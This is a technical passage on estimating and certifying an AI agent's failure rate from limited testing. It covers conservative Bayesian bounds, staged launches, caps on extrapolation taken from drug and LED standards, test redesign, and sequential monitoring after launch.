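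Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that confidence about a period much longer than the test has to come mostly from evidence gathered before the test. For example, if an evaluator initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then by Lindy's law a system that has run for time T without failure has a T/(T + H) chance of running for a further time H without failure. After two weeks without a serious failure, the agent would have only a 4% chance of finishing the year without one.

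Some reliability targets are still within reach. Two weeks are enough to estimate the agent's ordinary failure rate of 2%. Butler and Finelli also found that slow systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time for their ten-hour target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. An agent that receives 100 requests a day is also slow in this sense, although reviewers may need minutes to judge each answer.

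### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with the evaluator's prior beliefs. When a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few evaluators can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the evaluator to state only one or two beliefs, then uses the worst-case prior distribution consistent with them.

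Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start from a single number P, the probability that the system has no fault capable of causing the failure. They assume nothing about the failure rate if such a fault exists. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is on a single failure probability q per request, which gives

P(no failure in the next H | none in T) ≥ the minimum over q of [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+H)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

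An intermediate q harms the forecast most, because the test would probably have exposed a high q, and a very low q rarely causes a failure within the horizon. The result depends only on P and the ratio H/T. The table shows the P needed for 95% confidence. The row for 25 uses the same formula for the rest of the agent's year, and the other rows come from Bishop and colleagues.

| Future period ÷ length of test | Prior probability needed |
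|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 95% |

After the two-week test, an owner who was 50% sure beforehand can be 95% sure about the next three days. To be 95% sure about the rest of the year, the owner must have been 94% sure before the test, so the test adds only one percentage point.

That degree of prior confidence is implausible for a language model, but it may be reasonable for a simple safeguard around it. Pan and colleagues recommend sending tool calls through a separate program that the agent cannot disable. Such a program might block every refund above a fixed limit, and the owner could check its code far more thoroughly than they could check the model. That would justify confidence only about refunds above the limit, not about wrong advice or other failures that the program can't recognise.

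A weaker belief can still shorten a test. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than US drivers, an evaluator needs 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) puts this at 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars. With the method of Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 69 million miles are enough if the evaluator is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than US drivers. The test then only has to raise the odds that the cars are at least as safe as US drivers from 9:1 to 19:1. It is 206 million miles shorter, but its result depends on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified.

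These results hold only under several conditions:

- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
- The requests in the test are representative of future ones, and their outcomes are roughly independent.
- No failure of the relevant kind happens during the test. In the version of Bishop and colleagues, a single one removes all confidence, though the method of Zhao, Salako and colleagues allows for a few.
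- The evaluator repeats the worst-case calculation for every new claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. They also note that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### Launching in stages

Past operation justifies confidence in only a limited amount of future operation, so an owner can launch a few copies first and use their record to justify launching more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning for aircraft. Flight tests may cover about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make hundreds of millions. The tests can't support a claim about all those flights, but they may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months.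 The record from those six months then counts as evidence for the next six.

Suppose the agent's owner is 92% sure that a safeguard rules out serious failures. According to the table, after 14 days without a serious failure, the owner can be 95% confident that none will occur in the next 70 copy-days. Fifty copies would use up those copy-days in 34 hours, but five copies could run for two weeks. If no serious failure occurred, the owner would then have 84 copy-days of experience, enough for 30 copies to run for another two weeks. If those also ran without one, all fifty could then run for 50 days. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if copies are instead added at a steady rate, a horizon of five times the past exposure lasts only 1.45 times the past calendar time.

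Each stage can still have up to a 5% chance of a serious failure. Staging limits how many customers a hidden fault can affect, but the first customers bear the risk that the initial 92% was wrong. The calculation also fails if one event can affect every copy at once.

### What an honest certificate would contain

The evidence for a sigmoid forecast weakens in steps as the forecast moves away from the data, and the certificate's wording should change at each step. The results in the examples below are invented, except for the 28 failures.

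Inside the window, there are measurements on both sides of each point, so different curves that fit well usually give similar answers. A certificate could read:

From day 1 to day 14, version 3.2 of the agent failed on 28 of 1,400 customer requests. If the failures were independent, its underlying failure rate was between 1.3% and 2.7%, with 95% confidence.

Slightly beyond the window, a forecast is defensible if the data extend well past the inflection point. Reaching the inflection point is not enough, as the shortened battery records showed. The profile likelihood should also rule out floors that are much too high or too low, and different families of curves should agree. For an agent whose failure rate had fallen and visibly flattened by day 14, the certificate might read:

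> If the agent and its work do not change, we expect 0 to 5 failures in 100 requests on day 21. All three families of curves gave this range. In tests on 20 other agents, 19 forecasts over the same relative distance were correct.

Far beyond the window, the late part of the curve has to come from units that have already completed it. The certificate must identify those units and explain why the new one should resemble them. With 19 complete units, the n/(n + 1) bound supports this sentence:

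> We followed 19 comparable agents for a year. If this agent is exchangeable with them, there is a 95% chance that its failure rate on day 365 will not exceed 3.4%, the highest rate among the 19.

A hierarchical sigmoid might give a narrower range from fewer agents, but the certificate would then also have to state the assumed curve and how its parameters vary between agents.

If no unit has reached the ceiling or floor, the most a certificate can give is a limit on one side, and often not even that. The honest sentence reports the lack of information:

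This test does not determine the agent's long-run failure rate, because curves with floors of 0%, 0.5% and 1% fit the two weeks of data about equally well.

A forecast too weak for a certificate can still be useful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider extrapolated disengagement trends valuable for planning but unsuitable for basing safety decisions on. Similarly, an owner could use a sigmoid forecast to decide how many staff to hire to handle failures, and correct the number later.

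### How other fields cap extrapolation

Some industries limit how far a manufacturer may extrapolate, however narrow the calculated interval is. A drug manufacturer stores several batches, measures them at intervals, and fits a line to the results. The shelf life ends where the 95% confidence limit crosses the acceptable level. Qalitex's *ICH guidelines for stability testing* describes a long-standing cap from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators. The shelf life can be up to twice as long as the period with data, but no more than 12 months longer. Twelve months of data can support a shelf life of 24 months, and 24 months can support 36.

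The cap exists because extrapolation assumes the drug will keep changing in the same way. The manufacturer also has to continue the study, so later measurements can confirm or shorten the shelf life. The cap comes from an older guideline, Q1E. ICH published a new one, Q1, on 26 November 2026, and RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that regulators can now implement it. Manufacturers should therefore check its limits before relying on the old cap. At a conference on the draft, covered in RAPS's *Convergence*, a speaker called running the study until the product reaches its limit the "easiest way" to set a shelf life. Limited extrapolation and modelling were options when there was too little data.

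LED makers forecast further ahead, because a lamp may last for many years. The 2011 edition of the lighting industry's method, IES TM-21, fits an exponential curve to the gradual loss of light. The forecast may extend to six times the length of the test if at least 20 LEDs were tested, or 5.5 times if 10 to 19 were. The method does not allow forecasts from fewer than 10. A 6,000-hour test of 20 LEDs can therefore support a claim about 36,000 hours.

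For the agent's two-week test, the drug rule would permit a forecast to day 28 and the LED rule a forecast to day 84. Both fall far short of day 365, and even these limits may be too generous for an agent, because a supplier may replace its model or tools after the test, whereas a tablet's composition and an LED's design stay the same.

An evaluator could use backtests to cap how far ahead to forecast, setting the cap at the largest multiple of the test's length for which the intervals kept their coverage on earlier agents. Until such records exist, twice the length of the test is a reasonable default, because after a 14-day test the owner can check the forecast for day 28 just two weeks later.

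### Redesigning the two-week test

The agent's owner can learn much more in two weeks by changing the test. First, the owner should define ordinary and serious failures and record the type of each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when needed. If the records don't distinguish these errors, even an analysis meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic. For the agent, the log should separate wrongly refused refunds from wrongly granted ones. When a safeguard blocks a refund, a reviewer has to work out from the log whether the refund would have been wrong.

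Next, the owner runs 19 copies instead of one. Each copy processes a year's worth of realistic requests in order and keeps its memory throughout. At 30 seconds per request, the copies finish within the two weeks, having processed 693,500 requests between them. If there are no serious failures, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of about 0.16 serious failures per copy per year, compared with 78 from the original test. One copy would then have at least an 85% chance of a year without a serious failure, but fifty copies could still have about eight serious failures a year between them. These figures assume independent failures, a constant hazard, and simulated requests that resemble real ones.

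Software can detect unauthorised refunds, but people have to judge many ordinary answers, so the owner should decide where those reviews are most useful. A pilot run with one copy can show roughly where the failure rate starts to change. If this happens near request 10,000, the reviewers could check answers around requests 1,000, 7,000, 10,000, 13,000 and 36,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% between two of these points, they need about 3,800 answers at each, or 200 per copy. At two minutes per answer, reviewing all five points would take about 630 hours. Shared causes of failure would increase the number of answers needed.

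The owner can also use the accelerated copies to run a backtest. Before looking at the later results, the owner chooses the families of curves, the cut-off, the forecast point and the pass mark. The computer then fits each curve to the first 1,400 requests and forecasts the failure rate at request 36,500. All 19 copies use the same model, so together they count as one trial. The owner could repeat the backtest with older models that are still available. If 20 models gave independent results and the pass mark were 18 correct intervals, a method with 95% coverage would pass 92% of the time, and one with 80% coverage would pass 21%.

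The owner should report the forecast from every family of curves chosen in advance, including those that fit slightly less well. If the forecasts agree until day 28 and then diverge, the certificate should end at day 28.

Some copies still have to run for a full calendar year, because accelerated use doesn't include a year of changes in customers and tools. The first five copies of a staged launch can do this. If they start two months before the rest, they will usually be the first to show a fault that depends on age, such as an expired access key.

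### Monitoring and retesting

After launch, the owner will want to check the failure rate often, but repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test make false alarms more likely. With 20 evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. A running score avoids this problem. Suppose the owner tolerates a failure rate of 3% and wants to detect a rise to 6%. The score starts at 1, doubles with each failure (0.06/0.03), and is multiplied by about 0.97 with each success (0.94/0.97).

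If every request has at most a 3% chance of failure, whatever happened before it, the score does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how often the owner checks it. But after several good months, the score will be close to zero and would take longer to reach the alarm level if a new problem appeared. The owner can solve this by starting a new score every week, keeping the old ones running, and raising the alarm level to 20 × 52 = 1,040. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%. If the failure rate jumped to 6%, a new score would typically reach the alarm level after about 580 requests, or six days for one copy.

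A change to the agent requires new tests even if the score is low. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a trend across earlier versions is not enough by itself, so each new version needs some testing. Some agents change themselves by storing new skills or rewriting their instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change such an agent keeps as a new version, which the owner must test again.

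Old evidence can still reduce retesting if there is good reason to think that the change made nothing worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car meets a strict safety goal. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence in the required reliability is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to 90%. Further scenarios from the old area hardly help, because the assessor's prior beliefs, including how sure they are that the new area is no more dangerous, limit how high the confidence can go. After an update, the agent's owner could likewise count some of the old requests, but would need new ones to test the parts that changed.
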